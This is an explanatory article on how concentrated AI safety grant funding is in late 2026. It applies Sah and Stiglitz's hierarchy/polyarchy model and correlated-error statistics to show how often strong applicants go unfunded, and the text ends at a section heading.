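# Correlated evaluation errors when a few funders assess most AI alignment applicants

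## Who decides which alignment work gets funded

AI alignment research studies how to make artificial intelligence systems do what the people responsible for them intend. AI companies do much of this research in-house. Outside those companies, it depends heavily on grants, and a few philanthropic funders supply most of the grant money. These funders also pay for related work on AI policy, security and training, and the whole field is usually called AI safety. With so few funders, it matters both how often each one misjudges applicants and whether they misjudge the same people. Their error correlation is the degree to which their mistakes coincide among applicants of equal true quality.

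A second funder helps a researcher whose strong project was rejected by the first only if the two sometimes judge projects differently. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of two funders accepts 60% of strong projects. If their decisions on strong projects are independent, the researcher has a 60% chance with the second funder, and the two together miss 16% of strong projects, compared with 40% for one alone. If the second funder always makes the same decision as the first, she has no chance with it, and the two together still miss 40%, as would ten funders that all made the same decisions.

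### Two kinds of error

A false negative is a strong applicant or project that a funder rejects, and a false positive is a weak or harmful one that it funds. "Strong" and "weak" here describe what a well-informed judge would have expected at the time, because outcomes alone are a poor guide. EA Funds, which runs several donor-supported funds in the effective altruism movement, tells donors to its new AI fund that most grants will return little or nothing and that a rare large success makes up for the rest. On that view, a grant that achieved nothing may still have been a good bet.

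Funders learn more about the weak projects they fund than about the strong ones they reject. Grantees send reports, publish or fail to publish, and come back for more money, but funders usually lose track of rejected applicants. EA Funds points out that some of these applicants start a PhD or take a safer job because the money did not come in time. Nobody then finds out what their projects would have produced. If another funder supports a rejected applicant, the project goes ahead and the first funder can see the result. The known false negatives are therefore mostly projects that another funder supported. If all the funders in a field rejected the same strong applicants, their records would contain very little evidence of the mistake.

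Reviewing past grants does not remove the difficulty. Manifund, an online funding platform, gives budgets to individuals called regrantors, who make grants on their own judgment. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* reviews the best of these grants since 2023. Its top entry is the $143,000 that four regrantors gave in August 2023 to Timaeus, a new research group with no earlier funding. Timaeus later merged with another organisation, Resolution, which received $160 million from the field's largest funder. Manifund calculates that if its grant had been an investment, the stake would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it had spent on regranting in total. The $7.6 million reflects later fundraising, not the value of the research. Still, if payoffs are anywhere near this uneven, one false negative can lose more value than many false positives. Manifund reviewed only the grants its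 regrantors made, not the proposals they passed over, so the review does not show how many cases like Timaeus they missed.

### The funders in late 2026

The fullest public list of AI safety funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), and the figures here come from its 1 November edition. Manifund describes many of the numbers as best guesses from public information and warns that some money appears in more than one row. Staff counts are full-time equivalents working on AI safety and exclude most of the part-time evaluators several funders rely on.

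| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected for 2026 | Staff | Who may apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | 232 | $1bn | 75 | Applicants to a few open calls; its staff find most grants themselves |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0 | $250m | 3 | Nobody: no application route |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | no figure | $200m | 18 | Nobody at present: no open call |
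| Macroscopic | $30m | no figure | $100m | 11 | Anyone by email, though most get no reply |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | no figure | $100m | 12 | Nobody: no unsolicited requests |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35m | 88 | $64m | 10 | Charities and companies; individuals only through a sponsoring charity |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | 0 | $45m | 2 | Anyone |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | no figure | $40m | 1 | Nobody: no open application |
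| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | 27 | $20m | 2 | Mostly academics, through calls; none open for AI safety |
| BlueDot Impact | near $0 | 17 very small ones | $11m | 1 | Individuals and new projects |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | no figure | $10m | 2 | Individuals and early-stage organisations |
| Manifund | $6m | 144 projects | $8m | 2 | Anyone, with a public proposal |
| Transformative AI Fund, formerly the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) | $1.2m | 20 | $4m | 1 | Individuals, new organisations, new projects |

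Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until recently. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, supply most of its money. Its AI safety grants range from $12,000 to $160 million. It has open calls for training programmes and events, and in September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind, a call for founders of new AI safety organisations, with funding starting at $200,000. The $1 billion in the table is what Coefficient plans to spend on all catastrophic risks in 2026, so the amount for AI must be smaller. Its public database understates its AI funding because it omits some very large grants, including the $160 million for Resolution.

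Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and moves most of its money by recommending grants to them. It began 2026 with six AI grantmakers. The $200 million figure is a target from hiring materials that Longview has since removed from its website. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, makes grants of $100,000 to $15 million. Its "up to $100 million" for the year also covers animal welfare and other non-AI causes.

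The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the least certain entry. In June 2026 it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. It had not published a list of recipients by 1 November. Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, funds mainly academic research. It ran three calls for AI safety proposals in 2026, all now closed, and had announced no awards from them by 1 November.

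SFF distributes money mainly for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In its S-process, part-time recommenders state how valuable they think additional money for each applicant would be. In 2026 Moskovitz joined as a second funder, and the main round grew to $63.1 million across 115 grants, compared with an estimate of $14–28 million. In July 2026, Oliver Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* announced a program of the same name that lets several funders share one pool of applications and evaluators. Its first round is expected to grant about $45 million, but the results were still unpublished at the start of November.

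The LTFF has changed the most. Until 2024 it made 100 to 200 grants a year, typically of $10,000 to $150,000, and it was the well-known place for independent researchers to apply without an introduction. In 2025 it recorded 20 grants. Its managers closed it in August 2026. They explained in *Closing the LTFF* that they had better uses for their time and that grants to individuals, companies and policy-related projects created legal trouble for the charity that housed the fund. EA Funds replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which started with one full-time grantmaker and about $1 million.

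### How concentrated the money is

Coefficient accounts for 72% of the 2025 dollars in the table ($409 million of about $566 million) and 54% of those expected for 2026 ($1 billion of about $1.85 billion). Economists often turn such shares into an effective number of firms, and the measure works for funders too. If funder *i* holds a share *s*ᵢ of the money, the effective number is

N = 1 / Σ *s*ᵢ²

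which equals the number of funders when all are the same size and falls towards 1 as a single one comes to dominate. For 2025, N is about 1.8. For 2026 it is about 3.0. In money terms, then, thirteen names amount to roughly three equal funders.

Those figures depend heavily on what is counted. Without the OpenAI Foundation's unconfirmed $250 million, Coefficient's share for 2026 rises to 62%. If a third of Coefficient's $1 billion went to risks other than AI, its share would fall to 44%. Other rows also include money for other causes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an analysis of that year's 89 recipients, puts about 86% of SFF's money in AI. Some funders are missing, including the Future of Life Institute, which made eight grants worth $7.1 million in 2025, and Founders Pledge, which has given $500,000 to a team at the research organisation FAR.AI. Trace, a database that Manifund also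 maintains, covers more than 800 funders, using Manifund's own guesses for those that do not report their grants. Most of the 800 are small, however, and adding a few million dollars for some of them would barely change Coefficient's share.

Funders' shares look different when measured by number of grants rather than by money. Five rows of the table have a substantial number of grants for 2025, and Coefficient made 45% of that total. Over ten months of 2026, BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that recently began giving money at scale, made about 1,250 grants averaging roughly $7,300. Coefficient's public lists for the same period have 88 grants, averaging more than $3 million. BlueDot is now by far the largest funder in the field by number of applicants funded, with less than 1% of the expected money.

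Neither count fully tests the idea that a few funders assess nearly every applicant. That would require knowing how many applicants each funder considered, and few publish that number. One exception is grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, which set out in *We're building grantmaking.ai* to distribute $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000. It received 581 applications and funded 33, or 6%. Applicants are hard to count at Coefficient because its staff find most of its grants through their own research. If they never come across a strong group, it goes unfunded, but it is not strictly a false negative because nobody judged it. The premise therefore holds well when measured in dollars, particularly for large grants. For small grants, the evidence points to more funders making decisions, most of them new and with few staff.

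### What governments add

Public programmes add evaluators from outside this circle, but less new money than one might expect. The Alignment Project, run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, is a pooled fund of more than £27 million. Its backers include Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, both already in the table, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. A new evaluator therefore assesses applicants, but its budget comes partly from familiar sources. Much the same is true of a funding call on the safety of interacting AI systems, worth up to $10 million, which Schmidt Sciences ran in 2026 with Google DeepMind, the British research agency ARIA and others.

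In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which funds university-led work on interpretability, control and robustness. Awards in the current cycle are about $1.5 million over one year. Only US universities may apply, so an independent researcher rejected by philanthropic funders can't get funding from AI Forge unless a university takes her on.

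### Money, decision rights and judgments

One can count funders by sources of money, by holders of decision rights (the people or bodies whose approval is enough to release a grant), or by independent judgments (assessments that different people reach without relying on each other). These counts differ, and the number of independent judgments should matter most to a rejected applicant.

The money comes from fewer sources than the table suggests. Most of Coefficient's budget comes from Moskovitz, as do $29.0 million (46%) of SFF's 2026 main round and about $5 million of the first round at Lightcone Commons. The other $34.1 million at SFF comes from Tallinn, who also pledged $10 million to Lightcone Commons on condition that others matched it.

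By contrast, many people and organisations besides the original funders decide who gets the money. FAR.AI chooses the recipients of a grant programme funded with $12 million from Open Philanthropy, although only researchers nominated by experts can enter, according to *Grantmaking*, its page on the programme. BlueDot has a $25.6 million grant from Coefficient, which in September 2026 also handed it the programme for people moving into AI safety careers. SFF has around 40 people it calls Speculators, who each have $400,000 to $500,000 to give away between its main rounds. Manifund's 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025. One of them later explained, in a comment that Manifund published, that she gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind Lightcone Commons, partly because it "tends to have a harder time getting funding from the usual suspects". She thought the larger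 funders were missing something, and she could make the grant without anyone else's agreement.

The opposite arrangement also exists, where many people judge applications but one person has the right to decide. In 2025 twelve recommenders evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). According to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, Tallinn set how far to defer to each of them and could adjust the final amounts. Their opinions differed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment groups, got $1.56 million from the three recommenders of one track and $46,000 from the six of another. The recommenders also revised their numbers after talking to each other, so twelve probably overstates the number of independent judgments.

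Several people have held roles at more than one funder. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that he has taken part in SFF four times and will also evaluate for Lightcone Commons. Nate Soares has held both roles. Lowe Lundin heads the Transformative AI Fund, evaluates for Lightcone Commons and used to lead AI grantmaking at Astralis. Caleb Parikh led the LTFF, advises its successor and evaluates for Lightcone Commons. JueYan Zhang runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme.

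Applications can also move between funders, as when Lightcone Commons imported live ones from the LTFF, Manifund and grantmaking.ai. This gives applicants a real second chance, since most of the fifteen evaluators there had no part in the earlier decision. But some did, and applicants can't easily tell whose opinion settled either decision. The number of evaluators is at best an upper limit on the number of independent judgments, because people who have never met can still share a view of which research is worth doing.

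### A researcher who needs $50,000 and an organisation that needs $5 million

In November 2026, an independent researcher looking for $50,000 can apply directly to the Transformative AI Fund, Manifund, BlueDot, Lightcone Commons and the GTR AI Safety Fund, a new programme from the German investor Jan Beckers. Applying for BlueDot's grants for projects and career changes takes about 45 minutes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends grants to individuals only if they have a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives the money on their behalf. Coefficient has a general form for work that fits its field-building aims, but its staff rarely handle grants this small.

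The researcher has a fair number of places to apply, but the five that take her application directly expect to give a total of $78 million in 2026, about 4% of the money in the table, and have eight full-time staff between them. Some of these options are recent, and some earlier ones are gone. Someone changing careers could once apply to both Coefficient and the LTFF, but Coefficient now sends such applicants to BlueDot, and the LTFF has closed. The researcher also needs one funder to approve the full amount, because half of $50,000 may not be enough for her to leave her job.

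An organisation that needs $5 million has a different set of possible funders. The Transformative AI Fund does not expect to make grants above about $1 million, Manifund's stop at $500,000, and the largest SFF recommendation in 2025 was $2.0 million, to the AI Futures Project. Judging by budget, Coefficient, Longview, Macroscopic, Astralis and the OpenAI Foundation could plausibly provide the full amount. These five hold 89% of the expected 2026 money. Only Coefficient invites submissions at that scale, through Project Tailwind, which is for new organisations. Macroscopic reads email but leaves most of it unanswered. For the other three, the organisation must wait to be approached or find someone to introduce it.

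An established organisation can at least combine several funders. FAR.AI's 2025 commitments came from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and others, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). SFF recommended $919,000 that year, of which $719,000 was a pledge to match other donations. That amount helps an organisation survive a bad year, but it would not replace the money from a large funder that had decided against the work.

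Small funders' decisions also affect which projects large funders consider. BlueDot offers to introduce the new projects it funds to Coefficient and Longview, and Timaeus needed $143,000 from regrantors before it could become part of something that received $160 million. If every small funder turns down a founder in her first year, a large funder's staff will probably never hear of her.

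## Sah and Stiglitz's model of hierarchies and polyarchies

In the 1980s, the economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied how mistakes combine when several evaluators decide on the same projects, in order to compare market economies with planned ones. In a market, a second firm may take up an idea that the first turned down, but a rejection is final if a single agency makes all such decisions. A researcher who can apply to a second funder is in the same position as an inventor in a market. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984) sets out the basic model, and the *American Economic Review* published the paper in 1986.

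### Two screens in series or in parallel

A screen is one evaluator or funder that accepts or rejects projects and sometimes gets them wrong. The simplest version of the model, from Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, has only two types of project and needs five symbols:

- α is the fraction of projects that are strong.
- x₁ is the net gain from a strong project that goes ahead.
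- x₂ is the net loss from a weak project that goes ahead.
- p₁ is the probability that a screen accepts a strong project.
- p₂ is the probability that a screen accepts a weak one.

A screen has some skill, so p₁ is larger than p₂. It is also fallible, so p₁ is below 1 and p₂ is above 0.

In a hierarchy, a project must pass both screens. If each accepts it with probability p and their errors are independent, it goes ahead with probability p². In a polyarchy, a project that one screen rejects goes to the other, so it needs only one acceptance. The first screen accepts it with probability p, and the first rejects it and the second accepts it with probability (1 − p)p. The project therefore goes ahead with probability p + (1 − p)p = p(2 − p).

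The difference between the two arrangements is

p(2 − p) − p² = 2p(1 − p)

which is positive for any p between 0 and 1. That holds for p₁ and p₂ alike, so a polyarchy accepts more strong projects and also more weak ones. It makes fewer false negatives (Type I errors, in Sah and Stiglitz's terms) and more false positives (Type II errors). If screens never erred, the two arrangements would accept exactly the same projects.

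To see which is better overall, weight the extra acceptances by what they are worth. The polyarchy does better when

p₁(1 − p₁)αx₁ > p₂(1 − p₂)(1 − α)x₂

The left side is proportional to the polyarchy's extra gain from strong projects, and the right side to its extra loss from weak ones. Sah and Stiglitz explain the condition in terms of split decisions. Suppose both screens look at every project. Under either arrangement, projects with two approvals should go ahead and projects with two rejections should not. The arrangements differ only on projects with one approval and one rejection. The polyarchy is better if these projects are worth funding on average, and the hierarchy is better if they are not.

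The same inequality also shows whether to add a second screen to a single one. A second screen in parallel raises the probability of acceptance by p(1 − p), and a second screen in series lowers it by the same amount. If reconsidering rejected applicants is worthwhile, rechecking accepted ones is harmful, and vice versa. Before evaluation costs, a single screen is therefore never strictly the best of the three options.

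### An example with 1,000 applicants

The following numbers are invented. Of 1,000 applicants, 100 are strong and 900 are weak. A screen accepts 60% of the strong ones and 10% of the weak ones.

A single funder supports 60 strong applicants and 90 weak ones. A hierarchy of two funders supports 36 strong applicants (0.6² = 36%) and 9 weak ones (0.1² = 1%). A polyarchy of two funders supports 84 strong applicants (0.6 × 1.4 = 84%) and 171 weak ones (0.1 × 1.9 = 19%).

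The second independent funder thus adds 24 strong grants and 81 weak ones to what the first would have done. Adding it is worthwhile if a strong grant gains more than 81/24, or 3.375, times what a weak one loses. If a weak grant only wastes its money, the loss is the size of the grant. With grants of equal size, a strong one must then produce benefits worth more than 4.375 times its cost, which covers its own cost plus 3.375 times that amount for the expected losses on weak grants. A funder who believes that rare successes make up for all the other grants will find this condition easy to meet. If some weak grants do damage, x₂ is larger and the condition is harder to meet.

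Most of the additional grants go to weak applicants, even though the second funder is as skilled as the first. Weak applicants outnumber strong ones nine to one at the start, and about 20 to one (810 to 40) among those the first funder rejects.

### Why one funder can't simply lower its bar

If too many strong applicants go unfunded, the first funder could accept more applicants, which would be simpler than setting up a second funder. Comparing the two options requires an account of where evaluation errors come from. Sah and Stiglitz assume that an evaluator observes a project's true value plus random noise, and accepts the project if the observed value is above a cut-off.

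If the noise follows a normal distribution with the same variance for strong and weak applicants, acceptance rates of 60% and 10% imply that strong applicants score on average 1.53 standard deviations higher than weak ones, and that the cut-off is 1.28 standard deviations above the weak average. If the single funder lowered its cut-off to 0.88, it would accept 19% of weak applicants, the same 171 as the polyarchy. It would then accept about 74% of strong applicants, or 74 of them, compared with 84 for two independent funders. To accept 84 strong applicants, it would have to accept about 265 weak ones.

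Lowering the bar helps only applicants who scored slightly too low. A strong applicant whose proposal the evaluator badly misread is still rejected, but a second evaluator reads the proposal afresh and may well not repeat the mistake.

Two funders can also tighten their cut-offs. If each accepted only 5% of weak applicants, it would accept about 46% of strong ones. Together they would fund about 70 strong applicants and 88 weak ones, compared with 60 and 90 for the original single funder. This is better on both counts, whatever the values of x₁ and x₂, and the only drawback is the additional evaluation.

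The comparison depends on how uneven the payoffs are. If a strong grant gained about 30 times what a weak one loses, a single funder would do best with a very low bar, funding about 94 strong applicants and half of the weak ones. It would then do about as well as two funders who kept the original bar. But it would make about 550 grants from 1,000 applications, and two funders could lower their bars too.

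A better option for the single funder is to hire a second evaluator who reads every application independently. If the funder averaged the two scores and again accepted 171 weak applicants, it would find about 90 strong ones, more than two separate funders would find with the original bar. The benefit therefore comes from the second independent reading and doesn't strictly require a second source of money. Sah and Stiglitz exclude this option by assuming that evaluators can tell each other only "good" or "bad". That assumption is too strict for grantmakers, who can share scores and notes, though no one can write down everything that went into a judgment. Sharing also makes evaluators' judgments less independent if they see each other's views before forming their own.

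Sah and Stiglitz also considered the objection that a hierarchy can always decentralise itself, and so should never do worse than a polyarchy. They replied that anyone with the right to intervene will be expected to do so when something looks wrong, and must collect the information needed to do it. Only a firm commitment not to intervene makes a hierarchy equivalent to a polyarchy. A large funder comes close to such a commitment if it gives regrantors their own budgets and never overrules them, but if it freely vetoes their grants, the arrangement is a hierarchy again.

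*Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) explains why a screen in a polyarchy should usually be stricter than one in a hierarchy. Nobody checks its approvals, and some of the projects it sees have already been rejected by the other screen. Independent firms nevertheless tend to set their bars lower than would be best for all of them together, because each firm counts the full value of every project it accepts, even if the other firm would have accepted it anyway. Sah and Stiglitz call this a selection externality. Funders could reduce it by asking, before each grant, whether another funder would make it anyway.

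With fixed acceptance rates, a higher proportion of weak projects favours the hierarchy, but this can reverse when screens choose their own cut-offs. Sah and Stiglitz worked out a case with optimal cut-offs, where gains and losses are equal in size and the noise is uniformly distributed. In that case, the polyarchy does better whenever fewer than half of the projects are good, because its screens respond to a poor pool by becoming strict. This special case weakens the intuition that a field full of weak proposals needs more layers of approval.

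### Committees and the cost of evaluation

Between requiring everyone's approval and requiring only one person's, there are many intermediate rules. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, analysed a committee of n members that accepts a project when at least k of them approve. If each approves independently with probability p, the committee accepts with probability

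h(k, n) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. Setting k = n gives the acceptance rule of a hierarchy, and k = 1 that of a polyarchy.

The three forms require different numbers of evaluations. In a committee, every member reads every project. In a hierarchy, each evaluator after the first reads only the projects that the previous one approved, so a project goes through (1 − pⁿ)/(1 − p) evaluations on average. In a polyarchy, each evaluator after the first reads only the projects that all earlier ones rejected, so the average is [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]/p. The table applies these formulas to the 1,000 applicants. In its last row, each of two funders requires approval from two people, such as a programme officer and a director. Sah and Stiglitz call this form a polyarchy of hierarchies and loosely compare it to a market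 economy.

| Arrangement | Strong funded | Weak funded | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One funder | 60 | 90 | 1,000 |
| Hierarchy of two | 36 | 9 | 1,150 |
| Polyarchy of two | 84 | 171 | 1,850 |
| Hierarchy of three | 22 | 1 | 1,195 |
| Committee of three, two approvals needed | 65 | 25 | 3,000 |
| Polyarchy of three | 94 | 244 | 2,595 |
| Two funders, each a hierarchy of two | 59 | 18 | about 2,230 |

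The three-member committee funds slightly more strong applicants than the single funder and far fewer weak ones, but needs three times as many evaluations. Two funders with internal checks fund almost as many strong applicants as one funder without such checks, and a fifth as many weak ones. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures* (2001) reaches a similar general conclusion, that a pure hierarchy or a pure polyarchy is usually suboptimal.

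According to Sah, the best k is the smallest number of approvals at which a project's expected value is positive. With three evaluators, the applicants who get exactly one approval include about 29 strong and 219 weak applicants. Funding them makes sense only if a strong grant gains more than 7.6 times what a weak one loses. Below that ratio, requiring two approvals is better than requiring one. Independent funders can't easily apply such a rule, because each can make a grant without the others, so k is always 1.

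This matters more as the number of funders grows. A third independent funder adds only about 10 strong applicants to the 84 and another 73 weak ones. If ten funders all kept the original bar, nearly every strong applicant would get a grant, but so would about 586 of the 900 weak ones. Each funder would have to become much stricter to prevent so many weak applicants from getting grants.

Evaluation costs make a second funder harder to justify, because it has to read the 850 applications that the first one rejected, about 35 for each additional strong grant. If one evaluation costs e, adding the second funder is worthwhile when 24x₁ is greater than 81x₂ + 850e. Sah and Stiglitz show that the best number of screens in a polyarchy falls as evaluation becomes more expensive and rises as the pool of projects improves. The best number of levels in a hierarchy falls with either change.

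Evaluation also takes time. If every accepted project loses some value with each successive evaluation, the loss is largest in a hierarchy, smaller in a polyarchy, and smallest in a committee, where everyone reads at once. A researcher can avoid some of the wait by applying to two funders at the same time. Her chance of a grant stays the same, but both funders have to read her application even if the first would have said yes.

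### Tests with stock pickers and laboratory pairs

Testing the model requires knowing what would have happened to rejected projects. Grantmakers can rarely find out, but stock prices are public whether or not a fund buys the stock. In *Organizational structure as a determinant of performance*, Csaszar (2012) used this to study more than 150,000 stock-picking decisions by 609 mutual funds. He classified each fund's decision-making structure from descriptions by Morningstar, a company that rates funds, and estimated how often funds missed good assets and bought bad ones. Decentralised funds accepted more investments, missed fewer good ones and bought more bad ones, as the model predicts. This gives the model some support outside the laboratory, but funds choose their own structures, and managers who prefer to decide alone may have a different appetite for risk.

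Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2021), in *Context and Aggregation*, tested the model in an experiment with 176 participants. They randomly assigned each participant to work alone or in one of five kinds of pair. Each image showed a red circle on a horizontal line, and was good or bad according to a formula, unknown to participants, that combined the circle's size and position. Participants earned points for accepting good images and lost points for accepting bad ones. Everyone practised alone on 100 images, then judged 200 more in their assigned condition. The researchers analysed the last 50, when participants had mostly stopped improving.

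People working alone accepted 47% of images. Pairs in a basic hierarchy accepted 37%, and pairs in a basic polyarchy accepted 60%. The next table compares the error rates Christensen and colleagues measured with those expected if each member of a pair behaved exactly like a person working alone and the two erred independently.

| | Good images rejected | Bad images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, measured | 15.0% | 11.4% |
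| Hierarchy, measured | 29.4% | 7.3% |
| Hierarchy, calculated | 27.8% | 1.3% |
| Polyarchy, measured | 4.0% | 24.4% |
| Polyarchy, calculated | 2.3% | 21.5% |

The calculation gets the direction right in every case and is fairly close for polyarchies, but hierarchies accepted many more bad images than it predicts. Part of the gap arose because borderline images were difficult for both members, so their errors were not independent across all bad images. The rest of the explanation lies partly in how members of hierarchies changed their behaviour. They lowered their bars for approval, as Sah and Stiglitz predicted they should, though not by enough to cancel the effect of needing two approvals, and they became worse at telling good images from bad ones. Neither kind of pair was more accurate than one person. People alone made 87% of decisions correctly, compared with 86% for polyarchies and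 82% for hierarchies. This does not contradict the model, because about half of the images were good and the two kinds of error counted equally, so a second opinion of either kind could do little to improve decisions.

Members of the polyarchies did not tighten their bars, whether they shared the reward or each kept their own, and this is the finding that matters most for funders. In one variant the same person always judged first, and that person became more lenient. Christensen and colleagues suggest that people in a hierarchy notice that they depend on each other because every acceptance takes two of them, while people in a polyarchy overlook the other person because they can accept alone. If grantmakers behave in the same way, the example's fixed acceptance rates are more realistic than the optimal ones, and a second funder will bring more weak grants than it should in theory. But grantmakers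 may behave differently, because they know one another and have years to adjust, whereas these participants were anonymous to their partners and finished in about an hour.

### Assumptions that fit grantmaking badly

Sah and Stiglitz's model doesn't limit the number of projects that can go ahead. In the example, one funder makes 150 grants and a polyarchy of two makes 255, so adding the second funder requires 70% more money in total. If two funders instead split an existing budget, every weak grant may take the place of a strong one. The basic model also leaves out the effects of one project on another. Sah and Stiglitz note that these effects can strengthen the case for a hierarchy, for instance if one group's work makes another's less productive.

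Both screens in the model have the same acceptance rates, but real funders differ in skill, strictness and the type of work they understand. The formula is easy to adapt. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) gives the probability that screens A and B together accept as 1 − (1 − s_A)(1 − s_B), where s_A and s_B are their separate acceptance probabilities. Suppose the second funder in the example is stricter than the first and accepts 40% of strong applicants and 5% of weak ones. It then adds 16 strong grants and about 41 weak ones, so adding this funder is worthwhile once a strong grant gains about 2.5 times what a weak one loses. A more generous second funder could easily need a ratio above 3.375.

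The applicant pool is not fixed either, since researchers choose what to propose. Sah and Stiglitz extended the model to inventors who decide how many good and bad projects to develop. If inventors care only about acceptance, a polyarchy gives them less reason to aim for quality than a hierarchy does. In the example, a strong applicant is 36 times as likely as a weak one to be accepted in a hierarchy, but only 4.4 times as likely in a polyarchy. The polyarchy can give more reason to aim for quality if researchers also gain something from developing a project that nobody funds. With the example's acceptance rates, it attracts more strong proposals once that gain exceeds a fifth of the additional gain from acceptance.

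The most important assumption is that screens err independently. Sah states this explicitly for committees, where every member has the same chance of making a given error, independent of what the others do. The example's figure of 24 additional strong applicants depends on this assumption.

Funders' errors are least likely to be independent on unfamiliar proposals, where a second opinion would be most useful. Sah conjectures that evaluators often reject very good ideas that are unfamiliar, and that a field with few decision-makers therefore loses more of them. One of his examples is Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's paper on pricing options, which two economics journals rejected before one of them reversed its decision and published it. The example supports giving good work another chance, but it also shows two separate journals making the same mistake. Evaluators have few past cases to judge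 unfamiliar work by, so they rely more on their general beliefs about the field. Funders who share those beliefs will tend to reject the same unfamiliar proposals.

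## What it means for funders' errors to be correlated

Two funders' errors are correlated if, among applicants of equal true quality, a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other more likely. The higher the correlation, the more one wrong rejection lowers a strong applicant's chances elsewhere.

Medical statisticians face the same problem when they combine two diagnostic tests. A doctor who treats a patient if either test is positive is using a polyarchy, and one who treats only if both are positive is using a hierarchy. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes how the accuracy of such combinations depends on the correlation between the tests, which statisticians calculate separately for people with and without the disease. Funders' errors likewise have one correlation for strong applicants and another for weak ones.

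### Agreement without shared errors

Funders can agree without sharing errors, partly because they can both recognise quality. Two perfect judges would always agree without making any errors. In the example with 1,000 applicants, each funder accepts 60% of the 100 strong ones and 10% of the 900 weak ones. If their errors are independent, they make the same decision on 52% of strong applicants and 82% of weak ones, or 79% of everyone. The correlation coefficient between their decisions across the whole pool is 0.18. If both funders became more skilled, accepting 90% of strong applicants and 1% of weak ones, it would rise to 0.80 even though their errors were still independent.

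Comparing funders' agreement with chance doesn't solve the problem unless the comparison holds applicant quality fixed. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) compares how often all employers reject the same applicant with how often they would all reject if each judged a different, randomly chosen applicant. In the example, that baseline predicts that two funders will both reject 72.3% of applicants. Two funders with independent errors both reject 74.5%, because both tend to reject weak applicants, correctly. The comparison shows whether rejections cluster on the same people, but not how many of those rejections were mistakes.

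A better baseline is how often the evaluators would agree based on their accuracy alone. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* uses this baseline for diagnostic tests, treating two tests as positively dependent if they agree on healthy animals more often than their known accuracy predicts. Applying it to funders requires some way of knowing which applicants were strong.

### The chance that both funders reject a strong applicant

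Let q be one funder's false-negative rate, the probability that it rejects a strong applicant. Suppose the second funder copies the first one's decision with probability ρ, and otherwise decides independently with the same rate q. Both then reject a strong applicant with probability

ρq + (1 − ρ)q² = q² + ρq(1 − q)

The term q² is the chance of both funders rejecting a strong applicant if their decisions were independent, and ρq(1 − q) is what correlation adds. Here ρ is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two decisions, calculated among strong applicants only.

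The formula holds whether or not one funder copies the other, but copying is a convenient way to interpret ρ. At ρ = 0.5, the funders' decisions coincide as often as if the second funder had copied the first on half of the applications and decided the rest independently. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) proves an equivalent result for a measure that researchers use to compare the mistakes of people and image-recognition systems. The next table applies the formula with q = 0.4.

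| ρ | Both reject a strong applicant | Second accepts a strong applicant the first rejected | Strong funded by either | Weak funded by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 60% | 84 | 171 |
| 0.5 | 28% | 30% | 72 | about 130 |
| 1 | 40% | 0% | 60 | 90 |

The third column matters most to a researcher whom one funder has wrongly rejected. Her chance of being accepted by the second funder is (1 − ρ)(1 − q), so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same effect in medicine, where a second test detects fewer of the cases the first one missed when the two tests are positively dependent.

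The correlation can also be negative. If two funders with these rates never rejected the same strong applicant, ρ would be −0.67 and every strong applicant would be accepted by at least one of them.

When the funders have different false-negative rates, q_A and q_B, both reject with probability

q_A q_B + ρ√[q_A(1 − q_A) q_B(1 − q_B)]

and ρ can no longer reach 1. Suppose the first funder rejects 40% of strong applicants, and the second rejects those same people plus another 20%. The correlation is only 0.67, although the second funder would accept nobody whom the first had wrongly rejected. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) notes a similar limit on the image-recognition measure. For funders who differ in strictness, the share of one funder's false negatives that the other accepts is therefore a more useful number than ρ.

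Both numbers are hard to estimate. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval for their measure was still about 0.2 wide after 400 shared judgments. To reach even that precision, two alignment funders would need to have assessed many of the same applicants, and someone would have to establish which of those applicants were strong.

### What correlation does to weak grants

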